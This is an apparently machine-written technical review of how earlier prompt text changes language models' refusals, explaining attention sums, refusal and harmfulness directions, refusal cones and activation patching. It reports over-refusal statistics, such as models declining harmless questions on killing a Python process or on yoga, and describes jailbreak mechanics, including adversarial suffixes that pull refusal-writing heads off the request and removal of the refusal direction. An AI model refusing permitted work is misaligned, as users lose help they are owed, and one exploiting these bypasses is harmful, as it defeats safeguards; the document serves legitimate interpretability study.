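# How earlier context in a prompt changes a language model's refusals, as seen in its hidden states

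## How earlier text reaches a later decision

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. Developers train the versions behind chat assistants to follow instructions and to decline requests that could help someone do harm. The model computes a refusal the same way it computes any other response, using the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any pasted documents as well as the request itself. Changing the text around a request can therefore change whether the model refuses, even if the request is worded identically.

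In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B with ordinary fine-tuning refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, treating the question as a request for help with something illegal or harmful. The model might have given the command if the user had first mentioned a script that would not stop. Another version, trained on examples that contain a short reflection before the answer, wrote that the question was about programming and then gave the command. That sentence was a kind of context for the answer, but the two versions were also trained differently, so comparing them can't show how much of the change was due to the sentence alone.

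*XSTest* (2023), a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 safe prompts, which are harmless questions with alarming vocabulary. One configuration of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. The results for Mistral show the effect of earlier text more clearly. Mistral fully refused two of the 250 questions without a system prompt (a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and 24 of them (9.6%) with a system prompt of safety instructions.

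Some later models rarely make this mistake. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 safe prompts and found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of them and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. They also wrote 600 prompts for 30 scenarios, each harmless within its scenario but often not outside it, and ran them with and without the surrounding context. Removing the context generally lowered full compliance. However, outright refusals stayed level or fell slightly in three of the four models and rose sharply only in DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model. The rest of the lost compliance became partial refusals, a category that includes irrelevant answers, so some of it may be misunderstanding. Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define refusal differently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, counts any response that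 looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for as a refusal.

### Tokens, layers and the position where the answer begins

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream: a running sum of vectors at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. The value of that sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, each layer makes two additions:

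$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention part has several heads working in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions to the current one in weighted amounts. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, transforms each token's state separately. Its first matrix compares the state with a large set of learned patterns, a non-linear function lets strong matches through and damps weak ones, and its second matrix adds a vector to the stream for every pattern that matched. Because the MLP has no access to other positions, a sentence of context can affect a later answer only if attention carries information from that sentence to later positions.

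After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure. The first token of an answer therefore comes from the hidden state at a single position. In a chat model, that position is in the chat template, not the user's request. The template consists of fixed tokens that mark where system, user and assistant messages begin and end. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical template, in which one marker opens the user's turn, the instruction follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's.

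Two positions in the prompt matter below. The request position is the tokens of the user's request, or only the last one. The decision position is the template tokens just before the first word of the answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) make nearly the same distinction, between a "request span" and an "assistant-start span". They restored lost refusals by editing hidden states at the assistant-start tokens alone.

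"Decision" is a slightly loose term because a model can change course in the middle of an answer, but the opening tokens strongly influence what follows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a test of this on Olmo-3-7B, a base model (one without chat training), using the XSTest prompts and various short openings for the answer. An apologetic opening made the model refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, including the question about the Python process. Two versions of another opening, which differed only in the spacing before a shared word, produced harmful responses to 42.4% and 0.2% of the unsafe requests. The experimenters imposed these openings, so the results don't show what the model would have written on its own. They do show that the first few tokens can greatly change the answer, and the hidden state at the decision position determines the probabilities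 of the first token.

### What can flow where

The chat models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A fixed rule in the attention calculation, called the causal mask, sets the attention weight on every later token to zero.

Text placed before a request can change the request's hidden states at every layer, but text placed after it cannot. Both can affect the hidden state at the decision position, which comes after all the text. The same rule applies within the request. In the question about the Python process, the state for "kill" cannot draw on "Python process", which comes later, so the programming sense can form only at the later tokens unless an earlier sentence has already supplied it.

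The best evidence of how much prompt order matters in practice comes from reading comprehension. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 decoder-only models on multiple-choice questions about a passage, changing only whether the passage came before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, a gap of 14.72 percentage points. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage at all.

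The gap was nearly the same in instruction-tuned models and their base versions across nine matched pairs, which is evidence against the explanation that the passage-first order is simply more common in instruction training. Failure to retain the options through a long prompt did not explain the gap either, because the models repeated them as well or better. The gap did vary greatly with architecture. It shrank to 2.30 points in models that encode the whole prompt in both directions before generating, and to 0.02 points in encoder-only models, which have no causal mask.

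Ok and Lee then replaced the options' hidden states in the passage-last prompts with those from the passage-first prompts, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about two-fifths of the gap between the two orders. Repeating the options after the passage, so that they could attend to it, raised accuracy by 8.2 points. In the passage-first prompts, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.46%. The same models reach 54.54% with the passage last, so blocking attention evidently does more damage than reordering the prompt, and the drop it causes is a poor estimate of the effect of reordering.

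These results don't concern refusal, and choosing among four options is a different task from deciding whether to help. But the causal mask is the same in both cases, and the finding that the last position does not fully make up for context missing at earlier positions also carries over. When the options come before the passage, their states contain nothing about it. The last token can attend to both, but the model has to do the whole comparison in one step.

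Chowdhury and colleagues divide each role-play prompt into a persona description before the request, a scenario framing around it, and a suffix of task instructions and rules after it. The persona can alter the request's hidden states, but the suffix cannot because it comes after the request, so any effect it has on refusal must arise at later positions. Likewise, the apologetic opening given to Olmo left every hidden state of the Python question unchanged, and the model still refused.

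Information can also travel in stages. A head in an early layer may copy something from the context into the last token of the request, and a head in a later layer may copy it from there to the decision position. A researcher looking only at the later head would see it attending to the request as usual, with no sign that the information came from the context.

### The attention sum

What one head contributes is simple enough to write down. At the decision position $d$, the head adds to the residual stream

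$$\sum_{j \le d} A(d,j)\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state that the head reads at position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training and determines what the head copies from a state and in what form it writes the copy. The attention weight $A(d,j)$ says how much of the copy arrives. It comes from a match score $e_{dj}$ between the states at $d$ and $j$:

$$A(d,j) = \frac{\exp(e_{dj})}{\sum_{k \le d} \exp(e_{dk})} .$$

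Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Each new token adds a term to the denominator that normalizes them, so every older token's weight goes down unless the older tokens' match scores change.

To connect this with refusal one needs a direction to measure along. Arditi and colleagues found, in 13 open chat models, a direction in hidden-state space along which a shift raises or lowers refusal. Call it $r$, scaled to length 1. The head's push along $r$ is the part of its output that points that way:

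$$\text{push} = \sum_{j \le d} A(d,j)\, s_j, \qquad s_j = r \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The number $s_j$ is what token $j$ would contribute if it had all of the head's attention. It can be positive (towards refusal), negative or zero. Attention weights alone can mislead because they leave out the vectors being weighted, as Ferrando and colleagues point out for attention in general. For example, a head may put half its attention on a token with $s_j = 0$, and that token contributes nothing.

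The formula holds normalisation fixed. Before each attention and MLP step, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall spread or size, which is not a linear operation. If one records the scaling factor in a given run and treats it as a constant, the rescaling becomes linear (up to a constant offset), and the push splits exactly into one term per token. In the sums above, $x_j$ is the state after that rescaling. The sum therefore accounts only for what a head wrote in the recorded run. It does not predict what the head would write if the prompt changed, because the scaling factors and attention weights would change too.

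### A worked example and the four routes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a prompt contains only a request, and one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the request, where $s = 5$, and the remaining 0.4 on template tokens, where $s = 0$. Now suppose a sentence of context comes before the request.

| Tokens | Weight, alone | $s$, alone | Push, alone | Weight, with context | $s$, with context | Push, with context |
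|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Context | – | – | – | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Template | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.0 | 1.0 | | 0.7 |

The push towards refusal falls from 3.0 to 0.7, a loss of 2.3. It has three parts.

*Diverted attention* accounts for 1.5, because the request's weight drops by 0.3 and each unit of weight contributed 5. In the table, the context takes half of the total attention and every other share halves, as happens when new tokens are added and the old match scores stay the same.

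*The context's own writing* accounts for a loss of 0.5, because the context has a weight of 0.5 and pushes away from refusal at a rate of 1. If its $s$ were positive, this part would be a gain.

*The altered request state* accounts for the last 0.3. The request tokens attended to the context in earlier layers, so the head now copies a value of 4 from them instead of 5, and it weights that value by 0.3.

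This split depends on a choice of convention. It multiplies the lost attention by the old value of $s$, and the change in state by the new weight. With the new value of $s$ and the old weight instead, diverted attention contributes $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ and the altered state contributes $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The total is still 2.3, but 0.3 moves from the first part to the second because both the attention and the state changed. Comparisons between studies need the same convention, or a statement of how large this shared part is.

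If the same sentence came after the request, the causal mask would prevent it from changing the request's hidden state. With the table's weights, the request would contribute $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ and the context would still contribute −0.5, so the push would be 1.0 and the loss would be 2.0.

Arditi and colleagues studied the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat that write most strongly along the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions, adding either an adversarial suffix (a machine-optimised string that defeats refusal) or a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the heads' attention moved from the instruction to the suffix and their output along the refusal direction fell steeply, whereas the refusal signal stayed high with the random suffix. Added length alone was therefore not enough to weaken the heads' output; the new tokens also had to attract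 attention. This is the clearest demonstration of diverted attention in these sources, though it rests on one small model and one adversarial suffix.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) split the push by token, much as in the sum above, for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tokens of the original request contributed about equally to two groups of heads. Tokens of the surrounding attack text had opposite effects on the two groups, with median contributions of roughly −1.5 in one and +1.5 in the other on a standardised scale. This scale subtracts each head's average on benign prompts before multiplying by the attention weight, so a negative score means "below the benign average". In a head whose benign average is positive, a context token that writes nothing still gets a negative score. The figures therefore partly mix the effect of diverted attention with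 what the context itself writes.

A single head also contributes only a small share of the hidden state's projection onto $r$, which is how far the state extends along that direction. The projection sums the contributions of all heads and MLPs in the layers so far, plus that of the token's initial vector. One route can also act through another. For example, the hidden state at the request position may be altered in layer 10 because a layer 4 head at that position had its attention diverted to the context.

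In the fourth route, *changed downstream use*, the push along $r$ stays the same but later layers respond to it differently. An MLP can do this because its patterns rarely line up with a single direction. For example, again with invented numbers, a pattern in a later MLP might promote an apology. Its activity is the push along $r$ plus the state's component along some other direction $u$, minus a threshold of 2, or zero if the result is negative. Without the context, the push is 3.0 and the component along $u$ is 0, so the activity is 1.0. With the context, the push is still 3.0, but the context has added −1.5 along $u$. The result is −0.5, so the activity is zero. Normalisation can have a similar effect without any such pattern. If context enlarges the rest of the hidden state, the next rescaling shrinks the unchanged push along with everything else.

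This route is easy to miss because the context would change the answer without changing the measurement along $r$ at the decision position. Detecting it requires altering values inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

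## Separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

The direction $r$ in the sums above usually comes from a simple calculation called difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, records the hidden state $x(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad r = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

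Features that vary from prompt to prompt within a set tend to average out, which leaves whatever differs consistently between the sets. The projection of a new hidden state $x$ is $r \cdot x$, which is informative only when compared with the projections of other requests.

### The single-direction result of 2024

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the method to their 13 chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four existing test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and averaged over 128 of each. They repeated the subtraction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They then kept the candidate that worked best on 32 further instructions of each kind. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and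 the model's other behaviour had to change little.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. With the direction removed from their hidden states, they refused less often and wrote answers that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. Scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, so the removal had not simply broken the models. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, dropped. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these tests showed that the models needed something along this direction to refuse, and that adding more of it was enough to cause a refusal.

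Context still affected refusals after the removal. Without a system prompt, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in one benchmark. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it did so for 22.6%. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, and further analysis suggested that the wording of the two models' prompts did not fully explain the contrast. Even so, the Llama results suggest that earlier text can cause refusals through a mechanism that does not depend on the removed direction. Removal also left some refusals in a later replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), where the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

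Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and left open what the direction stands for, suggesting "harm" or "danger" as alternatives to refusal. Their data could not resolve this, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. As a simplification, suppose a hidden state is the sum of a baseline, a vector $a$ if the request is harmful, and a vector $b$ if the model is about to refuse. The difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones is then $a + b$, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two vectors. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers (baseline plus $a$) and harmless ones that it refuses (baseline plus $b$).

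### Harmfulness at the request position, refusal at the decision position

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected those two mismatched groups for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. Many of the answered harmful ones came from Sorry-Bench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, some of which models often answer. At each layer, the researchers computed the average state $\mu_{RH}$ of refused harmful requests and the average state $\mu_{AH}$ of answered harmless ones, and scored every test state $h$ by which average it resembled more:

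$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH}).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A positive score places a request with the refused harmful group.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive average scores and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative ones, so the hidden states grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, the signs were reversed and the states grouped by whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also scored the neighbouring tokens, and the last request token was the only one where both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

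On average, the refused XSTest questions scored as harmless despite their alarming vocabulary, which is evidence against the objection that the state at the request position only registers such words. Individual requests can still be misclassified.

The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them from the end of the prompt, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The deletion did not change any hidden state up to the end of the request, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The models still refused most harmful requests, so the template tokens strengthen refusal but are not its only source.

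Zhao and colleagues then steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction at the request position and a refusal direction at the decision position, and added each to the hidden states of harmless requests that the models normally answer. At the best layer in Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. They speculate that harmfulness contributes to a model's refusal but is not always sufficient for it.

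The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because both directions came mainly from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, but at two different tokens, and a model may represent the same information differently at different positions. The steering results don't settle the question either, because the model should refuse whether a vector makes a harmless request look harmful or triggers refusal directly.

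### The reply inversion task

In ordinary use, a harmful request leads to a refusal, so a signal for one tends to rise and fall with the other, and a correlation cannot show which of them the signal represents. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A signal that the request is harmful should then favour "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should still favour "No".

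| Request | Change to the hidden states | Answer if the direction carries harmfulness | Answer if it carries refusal | Result in Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly | No | Shifted to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Certainly | No | Generally stayed "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | No | Certainly | Tended towards "Certainly" |
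| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No | Certainly | Shifted to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | No | Certainly | Did not shift to "No" |

Every result fits the labels that Zhao and colleagues gave the directions, but some results are stronger evidence than others. When the answer stays the same, the vector may simply have had no effect. The best evidence about the refusal direction is the harmless request with that direction subtracted, because the answer changed to "Certainly", which makes no sense if the subtraction had made the request look less harmful.

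Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all the tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect when confined to the request. The two conditions therefore differ in both the vector and where it was added. In a further test that held the location fixed, they extracted directions at several neighbouring tokens and added each one to the same tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last request token flipped the most answers.

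The harmfulness direction also varies between risk categories. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" for every test request about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of the same requests, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%.

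When Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2's harmfulness scores to classify texts from an unfamiliar moderation dataset, accuracy on the unsafe categories ranged from 20.0% to 50.9%. Adding a few examples from that dataset to the reference group raised accuracy to between 83.3% and 94.7%. A low harmfulness score on unfamiliar text may therefore mean only that the reference examples were a poor match.

With that reservation, changing the prompt can affect the two scores differently. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Some persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness score as well. A separate group of papers studies the same gap under role-play.

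All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but work on other models also finds small overlaps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the harm direction with the change in hidden state that accompanies refusal in a multilingual model, and finds a similarity between -0.10 and 0.10 at every layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the overlap varies with depth, and that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers.

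### Different refusals, different directions

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy. The other five covered tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular.

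Steering largely erased these differences. Joad and colleagues chose 200 prompts, half of them harmful, so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Adding any of the 11 directions in Gemma raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. The model refused more often but didn't get better at choosing what to refuse. Most directions had similar effects in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, but the one for incomplete requests raised refusals to only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones in Llama, and had almost no effect in Qwen.

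Some of this sameness comes from the strength of the steering. Joad and colleagues chose strengths that would produce at least 90% refusals on harmful prompts, and rates near 100% leave little room for the directions to differ. However, they report that directions for most of the non-safety refusals approached 100% more slowly.

Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. On a common pool of harmful prompts, removing the direction for a single category stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals and 39.1% of Llama's, but between 0.9% and 73.5% of Qwen's. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for that direction in the common pool. Even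 in that analysis, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time for the non-safety categories. We would expect adding and removing to differ in this way if several overlapping signals can each trigger a refusal, because lowering one leaves the others in place.

The directions did change how the models refused. Steering with the direction for person-like questions made the models say they weren't human, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues looked for the source of this pattern using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds.

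*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested changes in the style of refusals while holding the decision to refuse nearly fixed. The experiment used ten prompts asking Gemma-2-9B about its own instructions, which the model already declined. Adding the direction that separates harmful from neutral requests raised the frequency of words about danger and harm from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80%. The reverse experiment, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect. The evidence is limited to ten prompts and a word count, but it shows that a projection can change greatly while the model continues to refuse.

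In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used tighter controls to compare two broad reasons for refusing. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person, and another asks for something unsafe or private. Each of these has a control with nearly the same wording that the model should answer. They kept a set only if all six of their models (three chat models and a version of each with extra refusal training) refused the first two prompts and answered both controls, which favours clear-cut cases.

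For each ground they averaged the difference between the refused prompts and their controls at the final prompt token, giving a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer of best agreement, the cosine similarity $c$ between these directions lay between 0.699 and 0.794. Son and colleagues then split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder at right angles to it:

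$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{type-specific part} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

The shared part came to 0.92–0.95 and the type-specific part to 0.32–0.39. Both follow from the cosine similarity $c$, so they add no new evidence. The scale also makes the shared part look large, because even two directions at right angles would each have a shared part of 0.71.

A probe trained to distinguish unsafe requests from their controls was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, about as accurate as on the safety prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. So the features that distinguish safety refusals are mostly present in knowledge refusals too, but the knowledge probe relies on features only weakly related to safety.

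The type-specific parts separated sharply only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the contrast between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that refusal is determined first and the grounds for it second. The measurements across layers fit this order, but the behavioural evidence is weaker. Adding either direction generally raised refusals, strongly in one refusal-trained model but only slightly in another, and the only evidence that the type-specific parts change the stated reason is a set of example outputs. All the prompts were single-turn.

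### Refusal cones

Difference in means yields one vector for each contrast, layer and position, so it can miss other directions that would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They looked for whole regions of such directions, called refusal cones. Given basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$ at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

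$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in the cones became weaker, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

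Vectors at right angles can still affect each other. If $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ from a hidden state leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged at that point:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x.$$

The next layer, however, computes its attention and MLP outputs from the altered state, and those outputs may contain less of $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in later layers, whichever of the two directions was removed. This is also a reason for caution about the low cosine similarities between harmfulness and refusal. They proposed a stricter standard called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer tested. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. Removing any one of them had some effect, and removing several together had a larger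 effect in Gemma 2 2B.

An imposed vector may push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by optimising a suffix that lowered the expression of one of the independent directions, so text alone can affect at least that one. They acknowledge that they found all their directions by optimising towards the same target responses, which may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also note that other regions may exist.

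### What a fall in one projection shows

Suppose a paragraph of context lowers the hidden state's projection onto $r$ at the decision position, where $r$ is estimated, as usual, from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The hidden state has then moved along $r$ towards the states of requests that the model answers. Given the steering results, the model has probably become less likely to refuse.

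A change in the projection onto $r$ does not show which component of the mixture changed. Suppose $r = 0.6a + 0.8b$, where $a$ now stands for a harmfulness direction and $b$ for a refusal direction, both of length 1 and at right angles, and the hidden state has a component of 5 along each. The projection is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. One piece of context might remove the harmfulness component and leave refusal at 5, giving $0 + 4 = 4$. Another might leave harmfulness at 5 and cut the refusal component to 1.25, giving $3 + 1 = 4$. The projection is the same in both cases, but in the second the model still represents the request as fully harmful. Distinguishing them requires a separate measurement of harmfulness, normally taken at the request position. Context placed after the request leaves that measurement unchanged, so the measurement cannot show what happened to harmfulness at later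 positions.

A model can also refuse when the projection is low. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the harmless requests that the model refused overlapped with the ones it answered, whereas Zhao and colleagues found such requests on the refusing side at the decision position. The disagreement may come from the models or the tasks, but a low value can't be treated as a general sign that the model will comply. Refusals of non-safety requests also persisted in Joad and colleagues' removal tests, which supports the same conclusion.

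Information can also move to a different direction without disappearing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. After one pass, the direction estimated at full depth separated harmful from harmless requests with scores of 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966 in three models, while probes fitted after one pass scored 0.960, 0.967 and 0.982. The experiment varied depth, not context, but a long preamble could shift the encoding in the same way. Measurements along a fixed $r$ would then suggest a loss of information even if a newly fitted probe could still recover it.

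A fall along $r$ also doesn't show that the fall caused the model to answer. One test is to add the lost amount back and see whether the model refuses again. Adding enough of $r$ makes models refuse even harmless questions, such as ones about yoga, so the added amount has to match what the context removed, and the model should still answer comparable harmless requests after the same addition.

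## How the effect of context is traced inside a model

To measure how much of the refusal signal a context removed, a researcher needs at least two recordings of the model's hidden states for the same request, one with the context and one without. The two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible, and most of the effort in such a study goes into matching them.

The researcher also needs the model's weights. Outsiders using a commercial service that returns only text, and perhaps a few token probabilities, can measure how often a context changes a refusal, but they can't read hidden states or overwrite them partway through a run. The experiments below therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their results extend to closed models only by analogy.

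### A study design

A reasonably complete design has six prompts per harmful request. The harmful request and a matched harmless one each appear alone, with neutral filler, and with the context under study.

The twin keeps the harmful request's topic, grammatical form and output format but drops its harmful aim. For example, a request about opening a neighbour's lock without a key might have a twin about oiling that lock. The twin shows how the context affects any request on the topic, whether or not the request is harmful. Writing good twins takes care. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and later found that one was still a harmful request and another was malformed. Leaving out both pairs changed the affected results by at most 0.81 percentage points.

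The filler shows what any added text of that length does. It should have the same number of tokens as the context, sit in the same place in the same message, and be unrelated to the request. No passage is perfectly neutral, so several fillers are better than one. They should also be ordinary text, since noise can distort the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of making a contrast prompt: swapping key words for similar ones of equal token length, and adding random noise to the words' vectors. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, noise made the most important MLP layers look two to five times as influential as word swaps did. In a smaller model, noise made a head that normally helps with the task appear to hinder it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use.

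The researcher then runs all the prompts and records the hidden states after every layer, at the request position and the decision position. Let $\bar h_k$ be the average state for the harmful requests in condition $k$, and $\bar b_k$ the average for their twins, both at one layer and position. The change specific to this context and to harmful requests is

$$\Delta = (\bar h_{\text{context}} - \bar b_{\text{context}}) - (\bar h_{\text{filler}} - \bar b_{\text{filler}}).$$

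Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful requests have an average projection onto the refusal direction of 7 when they stand alone, 6 with filler and 2 with the context. The raw fall is 5. If their harmless twins average 0.5 with filler and 0 with the context, $\Delta$ along that direction is $(2 - 0) - (6 - 0.5) = -3.5$. Of the other 1.5 in the raw fall, filler alone accounts for 1, and the context lowers the harmless requests by the remaining 0.5 too.

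The next step is to search for the sites that matter. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a researcher who tries every head on a few dozen requests will find some that look influential by chance. To guard against this, the researcher can choose sites using one set of requests, fix every setting, and then intervene on a separate set. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish exploratory experiments, which usually change one component at a time, from confirmatory ones, which change many at once to check a finished hypothesis. They recommend narrow differences between prompts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming.

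Chowdhury and colleagues used about a quarter of their requests for discovery, a quarter for checking and half for the final evaluation, keeping duplicates of a request in the same part. Even so, 230 of the 258 final requests had appeared in the project's earlier analyses, which could have suggested where to look. The researchers therefore treat the final results as a replication at fixed sites, not as an independent test of the whole search.

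### What each method can establish

| Method | A positive result shows | A null result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The hidden states contain the property in a form that this classifier can read | This classifier cannot read it there, though another might |
| Projection | The context moves the state along the chosen direction | The context does not move it along that direction, but may act along others or change how later layers respond |
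| Patching | The difference between the two prompts at that site affects the answer | Changing that site alone makes no difference, perhaps because other sites outweigh it |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the removed part, provided that the removal did not damage the model generally | The model can manage without the part, which may still contribute in normal runs |
| Steering | A push of that size along the vector can change the answer | That vector had no effect at that strength, layer and position |

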